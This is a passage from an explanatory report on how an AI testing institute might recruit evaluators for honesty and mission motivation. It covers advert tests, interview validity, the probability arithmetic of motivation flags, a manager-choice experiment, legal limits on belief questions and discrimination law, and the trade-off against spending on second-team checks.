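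| First year | A second team plants flaws and repeats some assessments | $36,000 | the evaluator and her manager | training and the yearly review |

The total is $97,800, or about 6% of the six salaries in the first year.

### The advert and the survey

The advert should state the salary, who receives the institute's reports and what the recipients can do with them. It can also mention career prospects, since the career poster that Ashraf and colleagues tested in Zambia attracted better health workers. The institute shows each of the advert's two versions to a random half of its audience.

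The university contacts applicants as soon as they apply. The institute never sees their answers, so applicants have less reason to fake them. If 120 of the 200 respond, the charity task costs $4,800 at $40 each, and the other $10,000 pays for the university's time. With 60 people per version, the university could reliably detect a difference between the adverts only if it were about half a standard deviation or larger, so it should combine several rounds before drawing conclusions.

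### The work test and the interview

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares how well common hiring methods predict job performance. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, have an average correlation of 0.42 with performance. The average is 0.33 for work samples, 0.31 for integrity tests, 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.07 for years of experience.

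These correlations vary widely between workplaces. In about one setting in ten, the correlation would be below 0.18 for a structured interview and below 0.21 for a work sample. Although a work sample is less accurate on average, it is slightly less likely to be nearly useless, which is a good reason to use both.

*Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023), a reply to Sackett and colleagues, points out that an interview is only a method and can measure almost any quality, so none of this evidence shows that interviews reveal motives. The institute should mainly ask about past behavior, for example what candidates did when they last found something their employer didn't want to hear. The two interviewers should each score the answers against a written standard before discussing them.

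### What one flag is worth, and what two are worth

Suppose the institute also wants to measure mission motivation, and 80 of its 200 applicants (40%) have it. A questionnaire flags 70% of those 80 people and 35% of the other 120. If p is the share of applicants who are mission-motivated, t the share of them the measure flags, and f the share of the others it flags, the probability that a flagged applicant is mission-motivated is

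pt / [pt + (1 − p)f] = 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.21) = 57%.

The questionnaire flags 56 people who are mission-motivated and 42 who aren't. A second, independent measure with the same accuracy would flag about 39 of the 56 and 15 of the 42, which raises the probability that a flagged person is mission-motivated to 73%. "Independent" means that, among people with the same motive, those flagged by one measure are no more likely to be flagged by the other.

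Coaching can remove most of this benefit. If it raises the false-flag rate from 35% to 60%, the questionnaire flags 72 people who aren't mission-motivated. A flagged applicant then has a 44% chance of being mission-motivated, barely more than the 40% chance for an applicant chosen at random.

Adding a personal statement wouldn't help, because an applicant who has learned what the institute wants to hear can say it in both measures. Suppose 46 of the 120 have learned the expected answers and always pass, while the other 74 still pass each measure 35% of the time. Each measure alone gives 72 false flags, as before. But 55 of these people pass both measures, along with the same 39 who are mission-motivated, so the probability that someone with two flags is mission-motivated is about 42%, slightly lower than after one flag.

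An interview question about a past sacrifice and a call to someone who witnessed it are a better pair. A dishonest applicant would have to invent an event and find a referee to confirm it. Even these two measures aren't fully independent, since a charming person may impress both the interviewer and the referee.

The institute can watch for coaching by recording the share of applicants each measure flags. In this example, the share rises from 49% to 64%. If that happened between two rounds with the same advert and salary, the institute should suspect that applicants had learned the expected answers, and replace the questions.

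Even if no one has been coached, an applicant with no flag has a 24% chance of being mission-motivated. Rejecting everyone the questionnaire doesn't flag would lose 24 of the 80 mission-motivated applicants, and requiring two flags would lose 41. If the institute required two flags from its 20 interviewees, it could expect only about five to remain for six jobs. It could reasonably use two flags to choose between finalists of similar ability, but not to reject people earlier.

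### How managers weigh ability against generosity

Finalists are rarely equal in ability, so managers have to decide how much skill they would give up for better motives. Leal (2025), in *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents*, studied a similar choice at McMaster University in Canada, mostly with students. Twenty participants acted as workers. Each decided how many of ten tokens to share with a stranger, losing 5 points for each token shared while the stranger gained 5. They then had a minute to solve ten addition problems.

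The workers then did two jobs. In each job, they chose how many of ten more problems to attempt. A correct answer earned 10 points for the worker and 10 for a manager. In one job, the worker got 15 points for skipping a problem and the manager got nothing, so a purely selfish worker would skip them all. In the other job, skipping earned nothing.

Another 96 participants acted as managers. They saw how many tokens each of 20 workers had shared and how many problems each had solved in the first test. Five of the workers were invented, but only real ones could affect the managers' pay. The managers ranked the workers for each job and gave each worker a value from 0 to 100 points, under Becker's procedure for discouraging false valuations. Leal excluded 18 managers whose values hardly distinguished between workers, leaving 78.

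In the job where skipping paid, managers valued an extra correct answer at almost 5 points and an extra shared token at just over 1.5. Leal describes this as about three to one, rising to about eight to one among managers from science, engineering and health faculties. But these ratios strictly apply when the other quality is zero, because the estimates allow each quality to increase the value of the other. For a worker with average scores, the simplest version of the estimates gives 5.1 points for an extra correct answer and 2.4 for an extra token, or about two to one.

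Managers disagreed most about workers who were able but selfish. One worker had solved all ten problems and shared nothing. For the job where skipping paid, 21 managers ranked this worker in their top three and 22 in their bottom five. Managers who had shared at least six tokens valued a shared token 76% more than other managers did, and a correct answer 36% less. Managers who were good at addition did not similarly favor workers like themselves.

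The experiment can't show which managers were right, because 20 workers are too few to establish how well sharing predicted effort. Also, nobody had told the workers that managers would judge them by their tokens, whereas job applicants know they are being judged. But interviewers could disagree as the managers did, so if the institute lets them weigh motive as they like, a candidate's chances will depend partly on who interviews her. The institute should therefore fix the weights before it reads any applications.

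### The offer and the first year

The compliance officer tells the interviewers only whether a finalist has a conflict of interest that the institute can't resolve. A finalist who owns shares in a developer can agree to sell them before she starts, and the interviewers don't need to know how much the shares are worth. The university asks people who decline an offer what they chose instead.

At the yearly review, the manager looks at the planted flaws each evaluator found and how often the second team disagreed with that evaluator. These results can help spot weaknesses but are too imprecise for ranking colleagues. For example, an evaluator who finds 14 of 20 planted flaws could have a true detection rate from about 50% to 90%.

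The university repeats its motivation questionnaire at the same time. To keep the answers anonymous, it reports averages only after combining answers from several intakes or employers. Motivation scores should not affect anyone's pay, because staff would then learn to report more enthusiasm each year.

### People who can't afford to look devoted

Sacrifices are easier for people with savings, so a test of motive that counts them can end up measuring wealth. The institute should pay applicants for the work test, offer a salary that people with debts and children can accept, and let applicants describe sacrifices of any size. A nurse who lost two shifts after reporting a dangerous ward may have given up more, relative to her means, than an engineer who turned down shares.

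Interviewers also tend to assume that a candidate who mentions pay cares less about the work. In experiments, this assumption biased hiring managers and business students against candidates who admitted to wanting external rewards, although there is ample evidence that penalising such candidates doesn't improve later performance. The institute can keep salary discussions away from the interviewers, so that asking about a pension doesn't lower a candidate's marks for commitment.

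### Questions about belief

Interviewers who look for concern about AI may reward people for agreeing with them. To prevent this, the institute could write two model answers to each question before the interviews, one written from the viewpoint of someone who expects an AI catastrophe and one from the viewpoint of someone who thinks such fears are exaggerated. If either answer couldn't get full marks under the scoring standard, the question is testing opinion, and the institute should rewrite it.

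Such questions can also be unlawful when a public employer asks them. In September 2026, a US federal judge stopped the government from asking applicants for civil service jobs how they would advance the president's executive orders. Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications* reports that applicants had to pick one or two orders or policies that mattered to them and explain how they would help carry them out. The unions that sued said over 70,000 job postings had included the question. Raymond's *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants* reports that the jobs ranged from crane operator to courier of nuclear materials.

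The government had defended the question as optional and said hiring decisions could not depend on political beliefs. The judge found that the unions would probably win, because the question asked for personal views on a political topic and linked them to the job. But he did not stop agencies from considering answers that applicants had already given (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*). The Supreme Court had earlier ruled against making government jobs conditional on political belief, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

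A public testing institute that asked applicants whether governments should pause AI development would take a similar risk. The institute could more safely ask what they would do if a manager told them to leave a dangerous result out of a report, because reporting such results is part of the job. The constitutional rule restricts government employers, and a private institute would have to check which other laws apply to it.

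### Tests that reject one group more often

American discrimination law covers private employers too, and it can apply to a test that never mentions race or sex. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces this law, cites a 1975 Supreme Court ruling that aptitude tests must predict, or correlate significantly with, important parts of the work. This requirement matters most when a test rejects one group much more often than another.

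Even useful tests can pass a smaller share of some groups than others. Sackett and colleagues report that white people score, on average, 0.67 standard deviations higher than Black people on work samples and 0.23 higher in structured interviews. With these gaps, if a work test and an interview each passed 30% of white applicants, the work test would pass only about 12% of Black applicants and the interview about 23%. The institute could reduce the effect by letting more people through the work test and relying more on the interview, but it would have to pay for more interviews.

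A mission questionnaire would be harder to defend than a work test, which at least resembles the job, because nobody has shown that the questionnaire predicts how well people evaluate AI models. The institute would need about 85 evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between questionnaire scores and later performance, which would take about 14 years at six hires a year. The institute should use the questionnaire only for research until several employers have pooled enough data to test it.

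National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that in October the EEOC submitted for review a rule that would withdraw its guidance on interpreting the requirements for such evidence. The rule is planned to take effect in January 2027. The Justice Department also argues that unequal results alone should not make an employer liable. However, applicants could still sue, because the liability comes from the Civil Rights Act, not the guidance. The institute should keep its scoring standards and results so that it can show why it rejected someone. These rules are American, so an institute in London or Brussels would need separate advice.

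### Spending the money on checks instead

The institute could avoid many of these problems by not selecting on motive. Suppose mission-motivated evaluators report an unwelcome result 90% of the time and others report it 70% of the time. If 40% of the staff are mission-motivated, the staff as a whole will report about 78% of such results. Hiring only people with two independent flags would raise this to about 85%. Having a second team check the evaluators' work would raise it to about 87%, without testing anyone's motives, if the checks increased the rate among those who aren't mission-motivated from 70% to 85%.

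If the checks raised that rate only to 75%, selection would work better than checks. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that checks can have a much larger effect, at least when combined with independent payment. In Leal's experiment, too, managers cared much less about workers' generosity once workers earned nothing for skipping problems, because even a selfish worker then had a reason to work.

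The institute can remove similar temptations from the evaluator's job. It can assign evaluators to developers at random, pay them the same whatever they find, and let them send unwelcome results to its board without a manager's approval. These changes also work on people whose motives weaken after hiring, which no interview test can prevent.

Repeating assessments takes skilled people, though, and an institute with only three evaluators may have nobody to spare. It could share a second team with another institute. Until it does, it depends more on hiring people who will report honestly when nobody checks, so it has more reason to spend time on references and questions about past conduct.
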